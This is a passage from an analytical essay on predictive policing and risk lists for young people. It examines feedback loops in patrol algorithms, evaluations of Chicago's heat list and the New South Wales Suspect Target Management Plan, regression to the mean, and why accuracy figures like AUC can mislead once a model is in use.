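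A model can predict recorded offences better than chance even if it cannot predict who offends. Suppose 1,000 young people each have a 50% chance of offending. The police already know half of them, and detect 60% of the offenders in that half but only 20% in the other. They therefore record offences by 150 of the first group and 50 of the second. A model that gives higher scores to youths known to the police would have an AUC of about 0.66 for recorded offences, but only 0.5 for actual offending, which is no better than guessing. ProKid's scores probably reflect real differences in offending to some extent, but we can't tell how much from the AUC.

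Police contact may also determine whether someone gets a score. In *Calculating children*, Evers describes ProKid23-, which was still in development after the police had discontinued two earlier versions. It calculates a risk score whenever the police register someone under 23 in one of their databases. An officer then reviews the score and may refer the person to youth services. A boy who lives where officers register more people will therefore be scored more often, even if he behaves the same as boys elsewhere.

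The gap between crime and police records varies from place to place. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) divides the recording of crime into two stages, in which a resident reports a crime and the police then accept the report. It cites research in Kensington, where middle-class residents generally reported crimes and had their reports accepted. Police tended not to accept reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

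Changes in police priorities can greatly alter arrest records. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of New York, where police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after a change of strategy. A model trained on those arrests would have registered the change in policing as a surge in crime.

### One officer and two areas

Detection errors can build up when predictions determine where the police look next. This is a risk with place-based predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and the force sends patrols there. The best-known product, PredPol, uses a model adapted from one for earthquake aftershocks. The model gives each area a background rate of crime, and every recorded incident temporarily raises that area's forecast.

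Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the problem with a much simpler model. They distinguish discovered incidents, which police record because an officer was present, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. At first they consider only discovered incidents. A force has one officer and two areas, A and B, and its records are balls in an urn, red for A and black for B. Each day goes as follows:

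1. The force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both A's share of the recorded crime and the chance that the officer goes there tomorrow.

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in both areas, so that patrols should be split equally. If 70% of the balls in the urn are red, the officer spends 70% of days in A and makes about 70% of all discoveries there. The new records have about the same split as the old ones, so nothing moves the share of red balls back towards 50%. The share drifts at random at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up.

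The starting data determine how likely each final split is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to A. If it starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, A's final share will almost certainly be between 57% and 63%. Those 600 red balls might come from years when the police patrolled A more. The system would then preserve the old imbalance forever, and the new records would seem to confirm it.

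Now suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. Starting from an equal split, the next new ball will be red with a probability of 47.6%, which matches A's true share. But once A's share of the urn falls to 47.6%, the officer visits A less often, and the probability falls to 45.2%. A's lower crime rate now counts twice, because the officer goes there less often and is less likely to find crime on each visit. This happens at every later share too, so A's share keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

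However, for A's share to fall from a half to a third, the number of records for B would typically have to grow about 2,000-fold, and no police force would keep the system running that long. The process is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the model discards old data, as PredPol does. In a simulation with drug-crime rates from two areas of Oakland, California, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. For a force whose areas have similar crime rates, the more immediate danger is that the system will repeat past patrol patterns.

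### Adding the incidents that residents report

Residents can report crime in an area that has no patrol, which limits the feedback. Suppose they report incidents in A and B at the true rates of 10 and 11 per 100 days, and the model gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight, one half each. Let *x* be the share of days the officer spends in A. Over 100 days, discoveries add 5*x* to A's total and reports add 5. B gains 5.5(1 − *x*) from discoveries and 5.5 from reports. The share stops changing when A's share of the additions equals *x*:

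*x* = (5*x* + 5) / (16 − 0.5*x*)

Multiplying out gives 0.5*x*² − 11*x* + 5 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.464, so A receives 46.4% of patrols, only slightly less than its true share of 47.6%. If reported incidents have a weight of 5%, the equation becomes 0.95*x*² − 2*x* + 0.5 = 0, and A's share of patrols falls to 29%.

| Weight of reported incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
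| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasize that residents' reports reduce the error without removing it. In the table's example, feedback causes little error when a force relies equally on residents' reports and what its own officers find, but a force that relies almost entirely on its officers' findings could leave A badly under-policed. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the training data comes from each source.

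### Correcting the records, and what the correction assumes

The error arises because the number of discovered incidents depends on how often the officer visits. If the officer spends a share *x* of days in A, discoveries there arrive at *x* times A's crime rate, and discoveries in B at (1 − *x*) times B's. Ensign and colleagues cancel the difference by discarding some of them at random. The force keeps each discovery in A with probability 1 − *x* and each discovery in B with probability *x*. The expected additions are then:

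- for A, *x*(1 − *x*) × A's crime rate
- for B, *x*(1 − *x*) × B's crime rate

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is the same for both areas, so the new records reflect the true ratio of crime. For example, if A and B have equal crime and the officer spends 90% of days in A, 90 of every 100 discoveries will be in A. The force keeps 10% of those 90 and 90% of the 10 from B, which leaves nine from each.

Thinning the records this way discards 82 out of 100. A police force could instead keep them all and give each record less weight where patrols are more frequent, which is a standard method in surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Residents' reports do not need thinning, because residents make them regardless of where officers are.

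Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, using simulated crime in Oakland. They only had to change the data they fed into the algorithm. The uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next, but the corrected ones fluctuated around the correct shares, although they were still noisy.

The correction depends on several assumptions that a real force may not meet:

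- The force knows the chance that it would patrol each area, and no area's chance is zero. If officers always go to the highest-scoring area, there are no discoveries elsewhere to reweight.
- A visit uncovers the same proportion of crime in both areas. If officers search people more readily in A, the correction leaves that bias in place.
- Residents report crime equally readily everywhere.
- Patrols do not change the amount of crime. A patrol that deters burglars makes the area look as if it never needed one.
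- The database shows whether an officer or a resident brought each incident to light.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy for a risk list. The police force would have to know how much more likely its officers are to notice a boy's offence if they visit him, and it cannot work that out from police records alone.

### Oakland, and the reply from Los Angeles

The urn model grew out of a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who asked where PredPol's algorithm would have sent police to look for drug crime in Oakland. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Isaac reports that the estimated drug users lived all over Oakland, while recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two largely non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent police to where drug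 crime had been recorded, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover more crime, giving each targeted location a 20% chance of additional recorded crime each day. The algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the places it had already selected.

Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. Lum adds, correctly, that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug users were wrong. But the result depends on the assumption about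 extra discoveries, which the simulation did not test, and no officer ever patrolled on the basis of these forecasts.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time to spare. The map, assigned at random, came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, and officers did not know which.

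The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests and recorded crime both roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. This is some evidence against a pure detection effect. If officers had only been detecting more minor offences in the algorithm's boxes, most detections would have added both a crime and an arrest, so arrests per crime should have risen.

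But the trial does not settle the main worry about feedback. It compared an algorithm with analysts who used the same department's information, so it would not reveal a bias common to both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether arrests were biased to begin with. Any records that built up during the trial were also available for both kinds of map, so comparing days could not detect a gradual feedback effect. The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* reports that Mohler co-founded PredPol. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that the trial's original 2015 report had several authors with a financial stake in the company.

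The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of crime. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Drug possession, the crime in the Oakland study, rarely has a victim who calls the police. In the urn model, reported incidents would therefore have a high weight in Los Angeles and a low weight in Oakland. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system forecasts arrests or discretionary crimes, or if it uses personal information. A list of young people scored on their police records could meet both conditions.

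### Baltimore, where the direction of bias changed

More recent work suggests that feedback is common in simulations but that its direction is hard to predict. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime has been densest. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Each day's forecast used the crimes that officers had detected and residents had reported so far.

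PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios, and in most of them it also distributed patrols more evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios under PredPol, and in six under hot-spot policing based on the past month. A police force that drops its software and returns to hot-spot maps may therefore still have a feedback problem.

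PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when they used all crimes. An assessor therefore cannot assume that another city's bias will reappear locally, or that a system is fair because it lacks the bias found in Oakland.

These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, although those records may reflect uneven policing. They gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols deterred no one. They mention that officers may be more vigilant in an area because the software has flagged it, which would make detection depend on the forecast as well as on the number of officers.

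Uneven crime reporting can bias predictions even without patrol feedback. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others, who generated artificial crimes and removed the ones that victims in each district would not have reported. Two forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom reported crime. Switching from arrests to victims' reports therefore reduces the error from patrol feedback but leaves the error from uneven reporting.

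### Checks an assessor can run

The most direct check for a risk list is to ask young people what they have done. An assessor can divide recorded offences by self-reported offences for flagged youths and for similar unflagged youths, then compare the two ratios. If each group admits to 100 offences, and the police recorded 40 by the flagged group and 20 by the other, the police appear to be twice as likely to record an offence by someone on the list. The same reasoning applies to a rise in arrests among people on a list such as Chicago's "heat list". Flagged youths may be less honest if they think the visiting officer will see their answers, so someone outside the police should do the interviews and keep them confidential.

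Victim surveys are more useful for assessing place-based systems. Victims often do not know who robbed them, so a survey cannot show whether a particular boy has offended, but it can show how much crime in an area is never reported to the police. Isaac cites an analysis of the American national survey from 1973 to 2005, in which victims reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. If recorded crime rises after patrols increase but the survey finds no more victims, better detection is the more likely explanation.

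Comparing residents' reports with officers' discoveries costs less, because the police usually have the data already. If discoveries rise while calls from residents stay level, the patrols have probably changed detection. But policing can also affect whether residents call. In research that Isaac cites, a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% rise in the reporting of household thefts. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A fall in calls may therefore mean that people have stopped trusting the police.

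This check has a further weakness for a risk list, because the police decide whom to suspect even when someone else reports the crime. If a neighbour reports a burglary, officers may think first of a boy they visit every month. The visits may therefore add his name to the record of a burglary that would have been reported anyway.

An assessor can also look at offences that rarely go unrecorded. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, forecast serious violent crime partly because its reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. But such crimes are rare. If 2% of the 500 boys on a list would commit one in a year, that is ten boys, and the effect of a programme that prevented three of these crimes would be indistinguishable from chance. Pooling several years of data helps, as does comparing serious violence with offences that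 officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. If recorded possession doubles among flagged boys while serious violence stays level, the police are probably just searching them more often.

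## Measuring what a risk list did to the people on it

To find out what a risk list has done, an evaluator needs to know how the people on it would have behaved if they had not been listed. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators have to estimate it from a comparison. In Chicago, they compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. In New South Wales, they compared listed people's behavior with their own behavior a year earlier. In Wisconsin, where schools rather than police use the scores, they compared flagged students with students who only just missed being flagged.

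### Chicago's list of likely homicide victims

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List, better known as the heat list. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list's first year. Almost all the people on the list were men, about three quarters were Black, and their average age at their last arrest was 23.

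The model behind the list estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide *victim* from only two counts in arrest records. The first was how many people arrested with him had later died by homicide. The second was how many homicide victims were one step further away, meaning they had been arrested with someone who had also been arrested with him. Recent links counted for more. For people with many links, the formula produced odds thousands of times higher than the general public's. The developers did not trust those figures, so they capped the score at "500+".

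The department meant to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. But a central office revised the names using its own intelligence, so the list left out some people with high scores and included others with lower ones.

District commanders received almost no instructions about what to do next. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting their homes or by approaching them when they saw them. The evaluation therefore tests the effect of a list that led to little besides more police contact.

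For comparison, the researchers started with 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Most had far lower risk scores than the listed people, so the researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled them. A person whose record implied a probability *p* of being on the list counted *p*/(1 − *p*) times, so someone with an 80% probability counted as four people and someone with a 10% probability as a ninth of a person. The weighted group closely matched the listed people on age, race, arrests and earlier police contact. Its average risk score was still lower (209 compared with 269), so the researchers also adjusted for the score. Because a few people had much of the total weight, the group was only as informative as 273 equally weighted people would have been.

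| Outcome in the following year | Odds for listed people (1 = same as comparison group) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37–1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28–3.9 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64–3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24–6.7 |

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the list did not change anyone's risk of getting shot or killed, but their evidence is weak. Based on their standard errors, the list could have cut the odds of getting shot by 60% or raised them by 75%, and they could not have distinguished either change from no effect. Murders were even rarer than shootings, with three victims among the 426 people on the list.

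Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month after the list began, but homicide was already falling. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false starting dates, they found a significant fall for every month back to October 2012. The largest was for February 2013, before the list existed. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so protecting the people on it could not have had much effect on the total.

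### Why did police arrest more of the listed people for shootings?

The one clear difference was in arrests for shootings, but the numbers were small, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong in 5 to 7% of such studies.

If the difference is real, being on the list may have provoked people into shooting (a labelling effect), or it may only have made police more likely to arrest them (secondary sanctioning).

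Saunders and colleagues tested whether police contact explained the link between being on the list and being arrested for a shooting. People on the list had 39% higher odds of some recorded contact with the police during the year. If visits and stops had provoked violence or helped officers discover it, the people with the most contact should have had the most shooting arrests, but contact had almost no association with shooting arrests. The path from the list to contact had a strength of 0.41 and the path from contact to a shooting arrest had a strength of 0.024. Multiplying them gives about 0.01 for the indirect path through contact. The direct path from the list to a shooting arrest was 1.06, about a hundred times as large.

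The police department offered an explanation that fits this result. When there was a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. That would lead to more arrests without more contact beforehand or more shootings.

The dates of the shootings could have tested this idea, because the list cannot have caused a shooting that happened before it existed. If many of the arrests had been for older shootings, case-closing would be the likely reason. But police records gave a date for only five of the nine, which is too few to decide the question. Four of those five shootings took place after the list began. The researchers also point out that commanders, who were usually frank about the pilot's faults, never mentioned a surge in shootings. This is weak evidence too, because nobody would notice a few extra shootings in a city with 405 homicides a year.

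Another possibility is that the central office, which used intelligence to decide who went on the list, added men whom officers already suspected of shootings. Those men would have had more shooting arrests with or without the list. The weighting cannot rule this out because the researchers had no data on that intelligence and so could not match on it.

Case-closing still seems to me the wrong thing to be reassured by, even if it is the best explanation.

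Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators, but they counted arrests, not convictions. The figures would look the same if the list had led detectives to the wrong men. The model had identified these people as likely victims, and officers then treated them as likely suspects. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, the list may have helped cause some of the outcomes counted as correct predictions.

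### A before-and-after comparison in New South Wales

The police in New South Wales, Australia, began using their Suspect Target Management Plan in the early 2000s and applied it to children until October 2023. Any officer could nominate someone, and the local command then assessed the person's risk and decided at a meeting whether to list him. Officers typically told him he was on the plan, then searched him regularly, checked whether he was obeying his bail conditions and ordered him to move on from public places. Similar programs elsewhere usually also offer help with jobs or housing, but this one did not.

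The state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR, published an evaluation in October 2020 and a revised version in February 2021. It covers 10,106 people whom police listed between 2005 and 2018, 27% of them under 18. The bureau compared each person's offending in the 12 months before listing with the 12 months after. To limit the effect of closer policing, it counted only offences proven in court that victims usually report or police rarely miss, such as burglary, theft, robbery and homicide.

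Among juveniles, 65% had at least one of these offences in the year before listing. After adjusting for age, criminal record and local conditions, the bureau found that this share fell by 14 percentage points in the year after. The fall for people of all ages was only six points, from 42%. But the share of juveniles who received a custodial sentence rose by seven points, from 13%. The bureau missed this rise in the first version of the evaluation because it had misclassified control orders, the juvenile equivalent of a prison sentence, as community penalties. In the revised version, it also describes the fall in offending as an association that the plan may not have caused.

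Counting only such offences does not fully remove the detection problem, because officers may still suspect the boys on their list first, as they seem to have done in Chicago. This would add proven offences after listing and hide part of any real fall in offending. A more serious problem makes any fall look larger than it is.

### Why offending falls even if the list does nothing

Suppose that 1,000 boys each have a 10% chance of committing an offence in any month, and that this chance never changes. They average 1.2 offences each a year, but in the first year about 111 of them commit three or more by chance. The police put those 111, who averaged 3.3 offences each, on a risk list. The next year they average 1.2, like everyone else. Their offending has fallen by more than 60%, although the list had no effect.

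This is regression to the mean. If you choose people because of an extreme result, part of that result was usually luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next year.

The same thing happens if the police are good at picking out high-risk boys. Suppose half the boys have a 5% monthly chance of offending and the other half 15%. The same rule now lists about 142 boys, 93% of them from the high-risk half, and the listed boys' average still falls from 3.4 offences to 1.7. Even a harmful list can look successful. If listing doubled the original 111 boys' monthly chance of offending to 20%, their average would still fall from 3.3 offences to 2.4 in the following year.

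Three critics raised this objection to the bureau's evaluation. Popovic (2020), in *Simulation experiment for ‘An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan’*, generated 10,000 artificial offenders who offended every 200 days on average. Each was listed about 100 days after a randomly chosen offence, and listing did not change how often they offended. Her results imply that 97% offended in the year before listing and 78% in the year after. The code exaggerates the drop because it limits each offender to 20 offences and some run out, but without that limit the share would still fall to about 84%. In her graph, as in the bureau's, offending climbed until the listing date and then dropped sharply.

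*Demonstrating an illusory reduction in crime via sampling* (Macdonald, 2020) loosened the simulated link between offending and listing, so that each offence only raised the chance of being listed. Offending still appeared to fall, but by just 9%. The size of the illusion therefore depends on how closely listing follows offending, and a simulation cannot show how large it was in New South Wales.

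The bureau's statistical model also compared people already on the plan with people about to join it. Watson (2020), in *A critical review of the BOSCAR report*, objected that this comparison is bound to mislead, because the offending of people about to join is rising towards the point at which police list them.

### How far the bureau's checks answer the critics

BOCSAR's *Response to comments on 'An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan'* (2021) concedes that the bureau had not considered this problem and may have overstated the fall. Oddly, the revised evaluation, published the same month, still argues that its estimates may be too low because offending was rising before people joined the plan. In the simulations, that rise results from the way people were selected.

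The bureau defended its main conclusion by repeating the analysis without the months closest to listing. If a short burst of offending had led police to list someone, leaving out the burst should remove the bias. For juveniles, the results were as follows:

| Period compared on each side of listing | Offended before | Offended after | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 65.4% | 49.8% | −14.2 points |
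| 24 months | 74.4% | 62.9% | −12.0 points |
| 12 months, without the nearest 3 | 45.4% | 38.2% | −6.1 points |
| 24 months, without the nearest 3 | 59.1% | 55.1% | −5.7 points |
| 24 months, without the nearest 6 | 49.0% | 49.1% | −4.0 points |

Most of the fall disappears. In the last row, the raw figures do not fall, and the remaining four-point fall comes entirely from the adjustment. The adjustment accounts for the juveniles being older and having longer records after listing, so the result depends on how well the model predicts how their offending would have changed with age anyway. For Aboriginal people of all ages, there was no statistically significant fall in any of the three checks that leave out months.

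Leaving out a few months removes the bias only if the police ignored all earlier offences. In the example of the 1,000 boys, the police counted offences over a whole year, so the boys' luck was just as bad nine months before listing as one month before, and leaving out three months would not help. BOCSAR reports that its checks still find a fall in Popovic's artificial data, where the plan has no effect by design. A fall that survives these checks may therefore still be due to the bias. The checks could also discard a real effect if the plan deterred people only for the first few months.

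The bureau's better reply to Popovic was that her artificial offenders were unrealistic. About 95% of them offended in the year before listing, compared with about 40% of the real people on the plan (though 65% of the juveniles). The bureau also said that offences per person fell by only 0.007 in her data, compared with 0.26 in the real data. The 0.007 figure is hard to reconcile with her code, in which the offence that triggers the listing adds almost one offence per person to the year before.

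BOCSAR also argued that the plan worked mainly by deterring people rather than locking them up, because offending fell mostly among those who spent little or no time in custody during the following year. But time in custody depends partly on whether a person offends. Grouping people by time in custody therefore puts those who happened to stay out of trouble into the low-custody groups, where offending will seem to have fallen even if the plan had no effect.

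The bureau also compared people on the plan with similar people who never joined it, but neither of the resulting estimates is reliable. It searched more than 1.3 million records per quarter for the closest matches it could find. After listing, people on the plan were 24 percentage points more likely to offend than their matches. When the bureau subtracted the gap that existed before listing, the plan was associated with a fall of eight percentage points. The first estimate includes that earlier gap, and the second counts the end of a temporary burst of offending as an effect of the plan.

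Watson thought that BOCSAR gave up on matching too easily, since many of the remaining differences were small. BOCSAR replied that police also considered factors missing from its data, such as addiction and criminal associates. Its graph supports this reply. Offending by the matched people did not rise before the listing date, so they were evidently not going through whatever the listed people were. The evaluation therefore does not show whether the plan reduced juvenile offending, increased it or had no effect.

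### What the police watchdog found

The state's police watchdog instead examined how officers treated the children on the plan. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Operation Tepito Final Report* (2023) covers 133 people under 18 who were on the plan after police revised it in November 2020. Their average age was 16. Police had identified 48% of them as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, although Aboriginal people make up about 4.5% of the state's young people.

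The revised plan included a Crime Severity Index to help commands choose whom to target. Each type of offence scored 185 minus its rank on a national list of seriousness, so murder, which ranks first, scored 184. The index added up a person's charges, usually over the past six months, and gave less weight to other police reports about him. It had several faults:

- Charges counted even if a court later dismissed them.
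- The same incident could count several times. An assault that led to one police report and two charges added three items to the score.
- Police reports raised the score, so frequent stops could push it up.

The police acknowledged the double counting and said they allowed for it by showing police commands only the people who scored above 400. But a higher cut-off does not correct the ranking, because a boy whose single incident led to several charges still moves ahead of one whose incident led to only one.

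Commands could also ignore the index. Of the 128 young people whose scores the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission could find, 38 scored below 400 and five scored zero. For 11 of those 38, the written reason for listing them did not match their charges. Police said one boy had been charged with four serious armed robberies, but his record showed one charge of armed robbery, plus three counts of robbery in company from a single incident.

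Police searched some young people repeatedly once they were on the plan. Officers searched one 33 times in about a year, another 45 times and a third 31 times, and found something in only four of those 109 searches. The plan's case files recorded 117 searches of the whole group, but the watchdog found another 340 in the main police database. Anyone using only the case files to judge whether the plan was working would have missed about three quarters of the searches.

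Officers also made home visits to 104 of the 133 young people, although only 14 of the young people's written plans mentioned home visits. One young person received 103 visits in six months. An officer recorded a 1:20 a.m. visit as successfully completed after the young person came out onto the balcony and asked why the police were there so early.

Police often did something quite different from what the written plans described. The stated aim for a 17-year-old boy in care with a history of threatening self-harm was to enrol him in youth programs. Police referred him to none, but went to his home 65 times in about four months, including 44 visits after 9 p.m. Another boy, aged 15, agreed to join a fitness program, and his mother was pleased with how his behavior had changed. Officers told the family that he would be coming off the plan, then made six more home visits.

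Such cases make the bureau's averages harder to interpret. If the 15-year-old stopped offending, the fitness program may have helped him despite the night visits, but a before-and-after comparison would make the whole plan look effective.

The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission concluded that the frequency and timing of these interactions were "unreasonable, unjust and oppressive". It also said some searches and visits may have been unlawful. It made no formal finding of maladministration because the police had by then agreed to stop using the plan on children.

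The police objected that the watchdog had not consulted victims of crime or examined what would happen to offending if the plan ended. That is true, and the watchdog's report cannot show whether the plan increased or reduced crime. But the bureau's figures cannot justify how police treated people on the list, because even a real fall in burglary would not explain why officers needed to visit a child four times in one day. The watchdog and the bureau also studied different versions of the plan, since the bureau's data end before the 2020 revision. However, the watchdog had reached similar conclusions about the earlier version after reviewing the records of 429 young people whom police listed between 2016 and 2018.

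On 3 October 2023 the police told the watchdog that they no longer applied the plan to anyone under 18 and would drop it for adults in December. They were still developing a replacement, which they described only as "a contemporary, fit for purpose approach" to serious crime and repeat offending.

### Wisconsin students on either side of a threshold

Chicago's original rule would have allowed a much better evaluation, because if police had listed everyone above a fixed score and nobody below it, Saunders and colleagues could have compared people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The central office's changes made that impossible. The New South Wales index had a cut-off of 400, but police commands listed people with scores above and below it.

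Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System comes closer to allowing such a comparison. It estimates how likely each student is to graduate from high school on time and sorts students into risk categories that their schools can see. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses almost a decade of data to examine whether these categories affected graduation.

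To illustrate the method, suppose a school flags students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. 500 students have predictions between 79% and 80%, and another 500 have predictions between 80% and 81%. The two groups are almost identical, so without the flag their graduation rates should differ by only about one point (79.5% and 80.5%). If 83% of the flagged group and 80.5% of the other group graduate, the flag appears to have raised the flagged group's graduation rate by 3.5 points.

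Regression to the mean does not bias this comparison, because both groups have nearly the same score and any bad luck behind it should be equally common in both. Graduation is also easier to measure than offending, because closer monitoring can uncover more offenses but not more graduates.

The main difficulty is that there are too few students near the threshold. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about five points either way, so an apparent gain of 3.5 points could easily be chance. Including students further from the threshold makes the estimate more precise but the groups less alike. Researchers usually deal with this by fitting a trend on each side of the threshold and measuring the jump between the two trends there.

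Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that the Wisconsin system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit. They also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, which would avoid scoring or singling out individual students.

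The Wisconsin flag carries no punishment. If the warning alone did serious damage, for example because teachers gave up on flagged students, those students should have graduated less often than nearly identical students without the flag. The estimate suggests they graduated more often, but it can't rule out no effect or a small harm. It also applies only to students near a threshold, and a student with a 20% chance of graduating might react quite differently.

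This is mildly reassuring about flags that lead to nothing worse than a teacher's concern, but it is little evidence about flags that bring police to the door at night. To get equally good evidence about its own list, a police force would have to apply its threshold without exceptions or leave a randomly chosen group of high scorers alone.

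## Reading accuracy figures after a model is in use

A police force that has done neither may still take a steady or rising AUC as a sign that its list works. Hospitals can make the same mistake with models that predict how patients will fare. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm the people it singles out while its AUC holds steady or even improves.

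In one hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing from it and turns away those who would have benefited. The untreated patients die even sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

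Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes than it had under the previous policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on its predictions. By this definition, a model that changes nothing is also self-fulfilling.

### How a harmful list gets the better score

Suppose a police force uses a model to score 200 boys who have offended before. The model gives half of them a 40% chance of reoffending and the other half a 20% chance, and both figures are right if nobody intervenes. The force has never visited any of the boys, but it now starts visiting the 100 with the higher score.

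When there are only two different scores, the AUC is the average of the share of reoffenders who had the higher score and the share of the other boys who had the lower one.

| Effect of the visits | Flagged boys who reoffend | Other boys who reoffend | Reoffenders with the higher score | Non-reoffenders with the lower score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 67% | 57% | 0.62 |
| Reoffending rises | 48 | 20 | 71% | 61% | 0.66 |
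| Reoffending falls | 32 | 20 | 62% | 54% | 0.58 |

The AUC is highest for the list that led eight more boys to reoffend, because that list widened the gap between the groups, and lowest for the list that kept eight boys out of trouble. A force that judged the lists by accuracy might scrap the one that reduced reoffending. With only 200 boys, each AUC also has a margin of error of about 0.07, so chance alone could reverse the order.

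When treatment goes to the people at high risk of a bad outcome, a model can be self-fulfilling only if the treatment makes the outcome worse for at least some people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this less likely in medicine, where a treatment usually has to show an average benefit in a trial before doctors can use it. Police visits rarely undergo such a test, and according to labelling theory, official attention can make people more likely to offend. The trials of court processing and diversion suggest an average effect somewhere between none and a modest increase in offending, so a police force has reason to take the possibility of harm seriously.

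### When a rising AUC is bad news

Whether a rising AUC means harm depends on what the model predicts and what happened before it was in use. In the table below, adapted from van Amsterdam and colleagues, people with high scores always get the treatment and people with low scores never do.

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as reoffending | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
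| Bad, such as reoffending | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good, such as survival | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good, such as survival | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The 200 boys belong in the first row and the radiotherapy patients in the last. The second row would apply to a police force that used to visit every boy with an arrest and now visits only the high scorers. Nothing has changed for the high scorers, so if the AUC rises, the low scorers must be offending less now that officers leave them alone.

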